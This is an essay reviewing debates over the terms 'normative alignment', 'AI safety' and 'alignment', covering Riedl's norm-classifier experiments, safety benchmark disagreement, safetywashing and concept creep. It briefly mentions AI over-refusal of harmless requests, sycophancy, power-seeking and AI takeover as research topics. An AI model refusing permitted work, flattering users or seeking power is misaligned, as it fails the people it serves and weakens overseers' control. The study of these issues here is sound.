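The total loss for the sentence is 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. For "He returned her purse", with the same word loss, the penalty is zero and the total is 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, so the penalty is meant to make it less likely to produce sentences like the first. Peng and colleagues kept the ordinary word loss in the total to stop the model from producing incoherent fragments.

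To test whether this worked, the researchers hired 70 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. At least three of them labelled each sentence, and the table gives the share of sentences that the majority judged non-normative.

| Stories | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 58.49% | 22.64% | 35.9 | 61% | 50 |
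| *Plotto* | 72.91% | 53.06% | 19.9 | 27% | 50 |
| Science fiction | 26.58% | 18.27% | 8.3 | 31% | 300 |

The relative reduction is the change divided by the starting share. For ROCStories, this is (58.49 − 22.64) / 58.49, or 61%. The abstract gives only the relative reductions, 27–61%, which could suggest that most of the non-normative text was gone, but more than half of the *Plotto* sentences were still non-normative afterwards.

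The test sets were also small, with about 50 sentences from each version of a model, so the true fall for *Plotto* could plausibly be from about 1 to 39 percentage points. For ROCStories the range is roughly 18 to 53 points, so the improvement there was almost certainly real.

But the largest improvement, on ROCStories, did not depend on Goofus and Gallant. The comic-trained classifier did not transfer well to those stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained another classifier on them. The improvement is therefore evidence for the training method, not for the idea that a children's comic can supply norms for general use. In the science fiction test, which did use the comic, the relative reduction was 55% when judged by the classifier but only 31% when judged by people. Training had apparently fitted the model's output to the classifier's judgments more than to people's.

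Peng and colleagues also checked whether "normative" just meant "pleasant" by running 600 sentences through both the norm classifier and a standard sentiment analysis tool. The two agreed on only about 53% of them. A sentence can, for example, describe someone cheerfully cheating a friend or sadly keeping a promise. This disagreement supports using a separate word for norms, although some of the mismatches were presumably errors by one of the tools.

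In 2021 members of the same group applied the idea to agents that play text-based games. Each agent received one reward for progress in the game and another, from the norm classifier, for acceptable behaviour. Riedl told Hidden Door that his work had made bots in simple environments more helpful and altruistic while they still tried to play the game.

The technology in these experiments is now out of date. The GPT-2 model had 117 million adjustable numbers, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger. The percentages don't measure how today's chatbots behave, but the experiments show what Riedl's group meant in practice by conforming to norms, and whose norms they used.

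### Who decides what is normal?

When the audience at the Stanford workshop asked Riedl who determines the norms, he answered that the relevant norms are those of the group that interacts with the system, Valenzuela and Harding report. This answer helps when the group shares the same norms, but many groups don't. For example, some families who use a hospital chatbot expect a doctor to tell them about a terminal illness before telling the patient, while others would be outraged by this. Both belong to the group that interacts with the chatbot, so somebody still has to choose which norms it should follow.

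The audience also asked how the norms of minorities would be included. Riedl acknowledged that this was partly a problem with data and that no technical solution existed yet.

His group's experiments illustrate the problem. For the *Plotto* test, Frazier and colleagues asked five workers based in the United States to label each sentence and discarded it if more than one disagreed with the rest. This reduced 900 sentences to 555. For science fiction, they discarded any sentence with a single dissenter, which reduced 800 to 445. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it means they tested the classifier only on behaviour about which American workers agreed, and left out the cases in which a minority might have had a different norm.

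Frazier and colleagues say that their classifiers reflect Western, specifically American, norms, and that other researchers could retrain them on stories from elsewhere. Peng and colleagues add that culture varies even within the United States. Another difficulty is that the comic never shows two acceptable ways to behave. Harrison (2024) later listed "Black and White Morality" as an issue in slides about extracting morals from comics.

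A system that learns norms can also work less well for people who do not follow them. At the Atlanta workshop where Riedl showed his slide, Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin described software that infers academics' gender from their written biographies. The software was more accurate for people who wrote as society expects of their gender. If a company used those inferences to make its decisions fair to men and women on average, it could still systematically harm people whose writing did not fit those expectations.

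Leaving a group's interests out of a system's objective may harm the group as well as deny it the benefits. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a mathematical argument about this at Stanford, from work with Simon Zhuang. Under certain assumptions, an optimiser that scores outcomes by only some of the things people care about will eventually make the rest arbitrarily bad, because it can raise its score by taking resources from them. Suppose a system divides a village hall's 30 hours a week among a choir, a football club and a prayer group, but its score counts only the choir and the football club. Every hour it takes from the prayer group raises the score, so it eventually takes them all. Members of the audience pointed out that the argument assumes people's interests are independent. If the choir wanted the prayer group's members to sing with it, the result might be different.

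Two other talks at the workshop described ways to ask people directly what rules AI should follow. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States, including African Americans and women. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed new ones. The project then trained a model on the rules that had enough support. This model performed as well as one trained on the company's rules and was slightly less biased.

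Both methods make clear whose norms they use, which is an improvement on taking norms from a comic, but they don't settle who should decide. Some in the audience worried that requiring consensus favours the majority, and others doubted whether an AI company should run a democratic process.

### When everyone expects the wrong thing

Some norms are unjust even if nearly everyone follows them. For example, an office might always have a junior woman take the minutes, though no rule requires it and most people have never thought about it. If a manager asks an AI assistant that has learned the office's norms to assign jobs for the next meeting, it will give the minutes to a junior woman. The assistant is normatively aligned by Riedl's definition, even though it has helped continue an unfair habit.

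Peng and colleagues write that non-normative behaviour is not necessarily immoral and only departs from the group's standards, so normative behaviour is not necessarily moral either. For example, a man who refuses to join his friends in bullying someone is non-normative among those friends.

In practice, Riedl's group did not accept every norm it found. Frazier and colleagues used only *Goofus and Gallant* comics from 1995 to 2017, because social conventions had changed greatly since the strip began. They also removed *Plotto* plots that were overtly racist or misogynistic. This can be defended on Riedl's terms, since those plots also violate the norms of 2019. But a team using the same method in 1950 would have had no such reason to remove them. If it had removed them anyway, it would have done so because they were wrong, even though they fit the norms of the time.

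Riedl could reasonably reply that his aim is modest. He told Conn that teaching ethics to robots really means helping them to "avoid conflict with society and culture at large", which does not require anyone to believe that society is right. He also said that AI systems should not treat all cultures the same way. If a system does not follow a community's norms, somebody has to overrule them, and in practice that would often be a technology company on another continent. The company might correct the unfair habit in the office, but it might equally override a family's mourning customs because it considers them inefficient. The same question of who decides arises for value alignment.

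A developer can combine a bias with other safeguards because a bias is not a constraint. For example, a system could follow most local customs but still refuse to discriminate. Frazier and colleagues described the learned bias as a prior, a starting assumption that further training can correct, and meant it to complement other methods.

This answers the objection but makes the label "normative alignment" less accurate. Somebody has to choose the safeguards, and will choose them because some norms are unacceptable however widely people follow them. That judgement needs a standard other than the norms. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, suggest where one might come from. They treat the values of a group's members and the norms that govern the group as separate things that can diverge as people join, leave or change their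 minds. In the office, most people may value fairness but not have noticed the habit. An assistant with information about both their values and the office's norms could point out the mismatch. It would then be using values to correct norms, so normative alignment would need some value alignment as well.

How serious the problem is depends largely on what the system does. If it chooses greetings or waits in queues, following local expectations is nearly always right, and a mistake does little harm. The more it influences who gets a job, a loan or a hearing, the more likely existing norms are to favour people who already have power.

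Norms also change, which is a problem for any method that trains them into a model only once. Gillian Hadfield, in *Current Research*, objects to the usual alignment methods because human norms are "dynamic, variable and incompletely specified". In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues for systems that understand a society's shared judgements and adapt as these change. Her criticism would apply to the GPT-2 experiment, but her proposal resembles Riedl's wish for systems that adjust to each social setting as people do.

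### Two meanings of "normative"

Social scientists often call behaviour normative when it follows a group's norms, while philosophers call a question normative when it is about what ought to be the case, whatever people expect. "Who usually takes the minutes?" is about a norm in the first sense, and "Who should take them?" is normative in the second. Riedl's definition uses the social scientists' meaning. A philosopher who saw only the name could reasonably take "normative alignment" to mean making a system do what it ought to do, which is close to the opposite of Riedl's meaning when the norm is unjust.

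Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, uses the philosophers' meaning. He divides the value alignment problem into a normative challenge, deciding which values a system's behaviour ought to fit, and a technical challenge, making it fit them. He therefore uses "normative" for one part of value alignment, not for an alternative to it.

Millière thinks that chatbot developers don't need to find the best possible values, and that a small set of norms most people can accept may be enough. He considers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness a reasonable start. These norms can conflict. If a novelist asks for a convincing poisoning scene, for example, a chatbot has reasons both to help and to hold back. Millière argues that people can stop and work out which norm matters more in the circumstances, whereas current training gives language models only "shallow behavioral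 dispositions". He thinks that training models to reason step by step has not solved this problem.

By that standard, alignment should go beyond a bias towards expected behaviour. Peng and colleagues' classifier classified each sentence without context, so it could not have distinguished a threat from a policeman's account of one. A system could do very well by Riedl's definition and still be unable to deliberate about norms in the way Millière has in mind.

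The two meanings are easy to mix up even within a single study. Frazier and colleagues took their training labels from a comic that teaches children how they ought to behave, but for the *Plotto* labels they asked workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is a different question. One of their examples of non-normative science fiction has Thrawn, a *Star Wars* villain, opening fire while his enemies are distracted. This wouldn't surprise anyone who knows the character, so the workers who called it non-normative were presumably judging it by some other standard. The word "expect" has the same double meaning. A teacher may expect a pupil to be on time, meaning that he should be, while also expecting him to be late because he always is.

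*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), a paper on agents that play text-based games, uses both meanings in a single sentence. It first defines "social value alignment" as behaviour that conforms to the norms a group expects in a given context, then says that for its agents this means behaving in less harmful and more beneficial ways. The two often coincide, since most groups have norms against theft and violence, but in the office they differ. The paper's definition is also very close to Riedl's normative alignment, although its term keeps "value", the word he was trying to replace.

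Other people now use Riedl's label for something else. *Normative alignment*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICML conference, presents it as a new paradigm for autonomous agents. It aims to support human flourishing, rely on concepts such as duty of care, and look beyond people's immediate wants to their long-term well-being. Like Riedl's work, the talk emphasizes context, and it also calls for input from society. But an agent that promotes long-term well-being would sometimes have to go against what people around it expect, for instance by discouraging a round of drinks that everyone at the table assumes will be ordered.

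"Normative alignment" is still somewhat clearer than "alignment with human values" when the writer uses it as Riedl does. It names one of the normative concepts that Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to state, and it may lead readers to ask whose norms are involved, though it does not specify them. The adjective alone also does not show which meaning of "normative" the writer intends. Peng and colleagues clarified their meaning in their abstract by defining non-normative text in brackets as text "in violation of social norms".

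## What does the ambiguity cost, and does it have uses?

Critics say that because "safety" and "alignment" lack clear definitions, nobody can compare the results of safety tests, researchers overlook each other's work, and some people get credit or money for solving a different problem from the one their readers have in mind.

The evidence for these drawbacks is uneven. Several teams have measured how much safety tests disagree. One study has measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are, but not whether their vocabulary separates them. The complaints about credit and money rest mostly on argument, as do nearly all the claims in favour of a broad term.

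### Test results that nobody can compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If two companies each report that their chatbot passed 95% of a safety benchmark, a hospital choosing between the chatbots needs to know whether both companies used the same benchmark.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) collected 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They wrote that safety has no unifying definition, and adopted a wide one. Their collection includes 33 datasets on social bias, 23 on moral and social values, and 53 that cover several kinds of harm. They also examined 29 leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported no safety results for 13 of these models, and used undisclosed private data for 11 of the other 16. Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14 of the open datasets, and six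 of those appeared in a single release.

These counts show that developers chose different tests, but confusion over the word "safety" may not be the reason. A company may prefer a test on which its model does well.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, asked a more searching question, which was whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing put models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these, dropping the ones that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. To compare two rankings they used Spearman's correlation,

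ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four models are out by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had near-zero or negative correlations. A buyer who picks the best model on one bias benchmark may therefore learn almost nothing about how it ranks on another.

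Some safety goals conflict. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful questions. Other benchmarks test for over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to kill weeds. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored high on refusal tended to score low on over-refusal benchmarks. Someone who reads only that a model "did well on safety" can't tell whether it avoids answering harmful questions or avoids refusing harmless ones.

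Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement may mean that a benchmark is bad, or that two good ones measure different parts of a complicated idea. They also grouped the benchmarks themselves, placing, for example, a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under safety detection. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from pairing tests whose creators never meant the same thing. A benchmark's scoring format also mattered more than its subject. In a statistical model that included both, the coefficient for a shared scoring format was twice the one for a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138).

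### One set of answers, five verdicts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) show the effect of scoring most clearly, in an experiment in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They used five popular benchmarks, each consisting of a set of questions and a scorer, which is a language model with instructions for judging the answers. They put every set of questions to 13 open models and had every scorer judge every answer, which gave 25 combinations of question set and scorer.

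The table gives the results for one set of questions, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions. The answers are the same in every row.

| Scorer | An answer is unsafe if it... | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | answers the question to some degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
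| HEx-PHI | largely complies with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses a small, old model that labeled nearly everything unsafe regardless of the questions, so the 97% probably reflects the model's poor accuracy as well as a strict rule. Without that scorer, the share still ranges from 12% to 45%.

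The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers. When a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. For eight of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive.

The choice of benchmark affected some models' rankings more than others. The safest model always ranked among the three safest, while a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, models' rankings on privacy and on other harms had an average correlation of 0.69. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended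 more on which benchmark was used than on the questions being about privacy.

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so they start with similar lists of what is harmful. They differ in what a model has to write before its answer counts as unsafe. Of the problems caused by leaving "unsafe" undefined, this is the best measured. But it arises among people who all use "safety" in the NLP sense, so it would remain even if effective altruists and verification researchers stopped using the word.

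### Narrower words had the same trouble

NLP researchers had already run into this problem with "bias", a term that looks much more specific than "safety". In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues surveyed 146 NLP papers on bias and found that the papers' reasons for studying it were often vague or inconsistent, and that many did not explain why the behaviour was harmful or to whom. The methods also matched the stated reasons poorly. For example, a paper might begin by discussing unfair hiring and then measure how closely a model associates "nurse" with "she", without connecting the two.

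The same year, Paula Fortuna and two colleagues compared six public datasets for detecting hateful, toxic or offensive language. They represented each label by the words in the messages given that label, then checked which labels were similar. The datasets defined equivalent concepts differently, so most were incompatible. A researcher who merges two such datasets to get more examples of "hate speech" may be training a system on two different concepts.

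Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in current bias benchmarks. A benchmark's gender questions agreed better with its own race questions than with another benchmark's gender questions. If "gender bias" were one property, two tests of it should rank models alike. The researchers add in a footnote, citing Blodgett's work, that there may be no single coherent concept of gender bias.

Benchmarks that don't test for harm have problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts, and found patterns in tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions researchers draw from the benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also could not clearly separate "reasoning" from "knowledge," although those terms are not contested. Safety benchmarks agree with each other less than ability benchmarks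 do, but part of the problem is that language models are hard to test.

A clearer definition would also leave some faults in place. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and that only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms. A refusal rate also leaves out how often people ask. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that make such requests. For the model Claude 3 Haiku, this gives:

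- self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 11 per million queries
- hate and toxicity: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 69 per million queries

The refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about six. Even a benchmark with a perfect definition of hate speech would not show the difference in frequency if it reported only refusals.

### Researchers who miss each other's work

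Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, including five in NLP, to find out whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same group, and they describe the gap between the two groups as a schism.

The number is harder to interpret than it looks because they sorted people by vocabulary. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and scored each paper by the share of its matches that came from the safety list. An author's score combined their papers' scores. "Jailbreaking" and "guardrails" were safety terms, while "hate speech" and "content moderation" were ethics terms. A team that stops a chatbot from writing racist abuse could therefore be placed in either group, depending on how it described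 the work.

This method also tends to give co-authors similar scores. Two people who have written only two papers, both together, get the same score whatever the papers are about. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, and the real figure was well above chance. But shuffling also removes the built-in resemblance between co-authors, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to that resemblance.

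Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors they could link through a chain of at most five collaborations:

| Pair | Linked within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

An ethics researcher was thus slightly easier to link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, mixed pairs differed from the average for the two groups by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. They also warn that contact depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. With shuffled labels the figure was 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network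 rather than the split between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the remaining separation mainly to separate conferences, funding and university departments. They also describe two substantive disagreements. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too general to build into a system. Shared definitions would not settle either dispute, and people who disagree about priorities have little reason to write papers together.

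Different words do make work harder to find, though, and there is some direct evidence for that. Röttger and colleagues found that a keyword search for safety datasets returned thousands of results but still missed relevant datasets whose descriptions never mention "safety", so they asked the research community instead. Over a period of months, they added 51 suggested datasets to their initial 44 and found another 49 by following references. A doctoral student with a week for background reading will probably miss a good deal. Choosing keywords was similarly difficult for the 281-paper review of alignment research.

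The loose boundaries also affect studies of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept 383 whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. The most common subject was noise and outliers, as when a classifier learns from mislabelled examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, the category that included the few papers on existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than its association with extinction suggests.

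That is right about the papers they counted, but the result depended heavily on how they searched. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so the query was bound to find many such papers. The search also left out the online forums where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work, and it stopped in November 2023. Roytburg and Miller introduce AI safety as a field concerned with deception and existential risk, but the example of a typical safety paper in their filter's instructions is a method for making language models produce less harmful content. A policymaker who wants to know what "AI safety researchers" work on would get a different answer from each study, because each counted different people.

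### Credit for the wrong work

"Safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, means presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They first scored 26 chat models for general ability by putting the results of 12 ability benchmarks on the same scale and finding the weighted combination that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the ability score and each safety benchmark, with the safety results arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.

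| Benchmark | A high score means that the model... | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
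| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ability benchmarks was about 0.68. Roughly half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work.

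In 2026 Desai and colleagues found something similar with newer models. Scores on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with general ability than with each other. BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, shows one reason. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning can improve its accuracy.

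It is unclear how often companies exploit this ambiguity. Ren and colleagues suggest that work gets labelled as safety research because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers want to win grants. They give an example, in which Google DeepMind reported performance on the BBQ questions that have a clear answer as a safety result, but they do not count cases. Some evidence points the other way. TruthfulQA was the most popular open dataset in the model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, and developers often presented it as a test of ability, which is what Ren and colleagues think it is.

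Greater ability can also make a system safer in the ordinary sense. If the pharmacy's chatbot learns more pharmacology and stops approving overdoses, its customers are better protected, even though any larger model might have shown the same improvement. Ren and colleagues define AI safety as research goals that experiments can separate from general ability, which excludes this improvement. They would answer that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that won't disappear as models grow. That is sensible advice about where to put effort, but the chatbot is still safer. Safety, unlike carbon emissions, has no agreed quantity that an inspector can measure, so an accusation of safetywashing depends partly on the accuser's definition.

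### Six problems with one name

Similar arguments surround "alignment". Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI's effects on human autonomy, lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- stopping AI agents from taking over
- making the way an AI processes information intelligible to people
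- getting an AI to solve problems as its user or designer specified them
- making sure AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves
- getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value
- making sure AI has good effects on society in the long term

Grietzer's main example is the third item, task reliability. Many mainstream researchers count steady progress on it as alignment work, while many people who worry about an AI takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement under a safety label. Suppose a team trains a coding assistant to follow its instructions more exactly. One side may believe that this obedience will carry over to much stronger systems, and the other that the team has only made a dangerous technology more useful. The two sides could argue about these claims about the future of AI, but Grietzer thinks they seldom do because each has built its claim into its definition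 of alignment.

Grietzer gives the example of a view he associates with Berkeley in the late 2010s, that an advanced AI agent either shares human values or tries to seize power. If that is true, teaching machines our values solves all the important problems at once, and it makes sense to give those problems a single name. Grietzer doubts that an AI needs complete knowledge of people's values to treat them well, since people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about. He also doubts that such knowledge is enough, since a system can understand what people value and be indifferent to it.

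Readers who replied to the essay were divided. One agreed that the term causes confusion but preferred to add detail to "alignment" rather than drop it, and noted that some items already have names, such as "interpretability" for the second. Another compared the word to "ethics", which covers everything from organ donation to whether moral claims can be true, but is still more informative than "philosophy". Another comment cited a machine learning workshop that used "alignment" mostly to mean task reliability. This confirms that the usage exists, but neither the essay nor the replies measure how much effort the confusion has wasted.

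Jessica Dai's criticism in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) is sharper. She argues that AI may cause suffering that is "widespread, concrete, and acute", and that alignment research is poorly equipped to deal with it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots, and RLHF suits that business very well because it adjusts a model until people like its answers. Dai compares RLHF to a focus group and argues that it produces a chatbot that sounds good but isn't necessarily good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both described a shy, studious young woman called Mei who chafed against her parents' high expectations.

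Dai does not want the companies to stop, and accepts that their methods might help with some concrete harms. She wants more attention to how institutions use algorithms. In criminal justice, for example, an algorithm might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities among them, and changing how a chatbot talks to people would not reveal this.

Dai's strongest support comes from Ren and colleagues, whose results show that a test of "alignment" with people's preferences is largely a test of how capable the model is. But a commercial motive doesn't show that the work fails. A pharmacy, for example, has good business reasons to want a chatbot that doesn't approve overdoses. Dai also gives no figures for what the companies spend, or for what they would spend on present harms if they used a different word. Her two chatbot answers illustrate a stereotype that RLHF left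 in place, but they can't show how common it was, even at the time.

Whether effort has been misdirected also depends on its intended goal. A donor who expected work on extinction might call a grant that makes chatbots less racist a waste, even though a donor who wanted less racism would consider it well spent.

### What a broad word is good for

The ambiguity that lets those two donors support the same fund can also be an advantage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to extinction keeps out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of the field, and leads people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures in general. They think a broad meaning would bring in more people and money, and that newcomers might bring new perspectives to existential risk itself. These claims are plausible, but their review counted papers and did not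 ask anyone why they had joined the field or stayed away.

It is hard to credit a shared term with bringing safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller see common ground between the two fields in the broad support for a 2023 call to pause the development of the most powerful systems. But Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other ethics researchers publicly criticised that call for its focus on hypothetical future risks. Roytburg and Miller's technical examples are better. Tools that safety researchers developed to inspect a model's inner workings could help to audit it for discrimination, and ethics researchers' methods for consulting the public could help to decide which values a model should learn. A shared name might help the two groups to meet, but they could borrow each other's methods without one.

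There is slightly more evidence that the ambiguity helps newcomers. Röttger and colleagues put their first list of datasets on a public website under the heading of safety, and researchers and practitioners sent in more datasets than the list had started with. Because the heading was broad, someone looking for a test for gender bias can also come across tests for flattery or power-seeking. This benefit is modest, and it depended on sorting the datasets by purpose so that visitors did not have to rely on the word "safety" alone. Nobody has tested whether a narrower heading would have attracted fewer contributors.

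Of the ambiguity's possible uses, attracting funding has the least evidence. Open Philanthropy's support for Bowman's group brought money into NLP, but Bowman mostly used "AI safety" in the narrow sense, so it is weak evidence that ambiguity attracts funding. A broad label might attract a wider range of donors, but it also makes it easier for applicants to present unrelated work as safety, which is one of the routes to safetywashing that Ren and colleagues describe.

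## Should "AI safety" be narrowed, kept broad or replaced?

Proposals for dealing with this ambiguity range from limiting "AI safety" to catastrophes to dropping the phrase. They draw partly on different accounts of what "safety" meant before AI researchers adopted the term.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is "bullying," which researchers in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The term then spread "vertically" to milder cases, such as unintentional acts, and "horizontally" to new kinds of cases, such as shunning a colleague or sending abuse online.

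In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has spread in both directions since people began applying it to AI. They start from safety science, the field behind the safety rules for cars, aircraft and power stations. In that field, a system is usually considered safe if it does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and each industry decides how much risk to accept. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Damage to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but not a bad mood.

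The meaning of "safety" spread horizontally to new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages one race. It also spread vertically to milder harms to people's emotional wellbeing, and some researchers now want safety tests for language models to cover mental health. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this spread to changes in the technology. Older systems followed fixed rules in a single domain, which limited the kinds of damage they could do. A chatbot can make its users emotionally dependent on it, which a reactor's control system cannot do.

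Their evidence consists of quotations from research papers, laws and official reports, which show that people now use the word broadly, but not when the change happened or how common each meaning is. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields, not just two periods. According to Krueger's history of the phrase, in about 2015 "AI safety" meant preventing extinction, which would make extinction the original concern and discrimination a later addition. Both accounts can be right if theirs describes the word "safety" and Krueger's describes the phrase "AI safety".

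It is also odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since death is already a harm to human health in the traditional sense. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes cases where people could survive but permanently lose control of their future, and safety engineers have no established way to assess that.

They name two benefits of the widening but do not say whether it is good or bad overall. First, broader risk assessments can reveal how harms interact. For example, a hospital that checks triage software only for crashes could miss that it gives some ethnic groups a lower priority, which delays their treatment. The second benefit concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" can refer to many harms, a developer writing a safety case has to explain which harms the case covers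 and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

A broad definition of AI safety leads to quarrels over what belongs in the field and creates more work than any one discipline can do. After Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Some researchers who work on reliable AI also dislike being associated with effective altruism. Fearnley and Habli add that a vague concept makes safetywashing easier.

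The benefit for safety cases is less convincing than the others, because the safety case, not the broad meaning, requires a developer to be specific. Without a safety case, a company can use the broad meaning and still say only that its product is safe. Fearnley and Habli advise researchers and policymakers to state what they mean by safety. That takes a sentence or two in a paper, but it does not help someone who has to name an institute or a conference topic.

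### The argument for keeping it broad

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. They think many researchers would accept it if asked, but in practice treat privacy, bias and misinformation as outside AI safety.

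They reject two rival definitions. The Catastrophic Conception defines AI safety as only or mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. The Engineering Conception includes research only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating their likelihood. Fearnley and Habli's baseline instead restricts the kinds of harm, but not the methods for studying them.

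Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition it would be best to have, an approach that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition to do two jobs. It should explain what unites the research that people already agree is AI safety, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agreed examples are very different from each other. They include experiments with adversarial inputs and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power.
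2. The experiments concern today's systems as much as future ones, so the Catastrophic Conception cannot explain why they belong. The philosophical work does not use engineering methods, so the Engineering Conception cannot explain why it belongs. Both kinds of research aim to reduce harm from AI.
3. Research on bias and misinformation has the same aim, so it belongs too. The causes may also be the same. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.
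4. Definitions affect which projects receive money and which experts governments consult. A community organised around catastrophes would automatically put a good remedy for a present harm behind its own projects. One organised around engineering would do the same to a good proposal for licensing powerful models.
5. A community that ranked projects only by how well they reduce harm would avoid both mistakes, so the Safety Conception also does the second job best.

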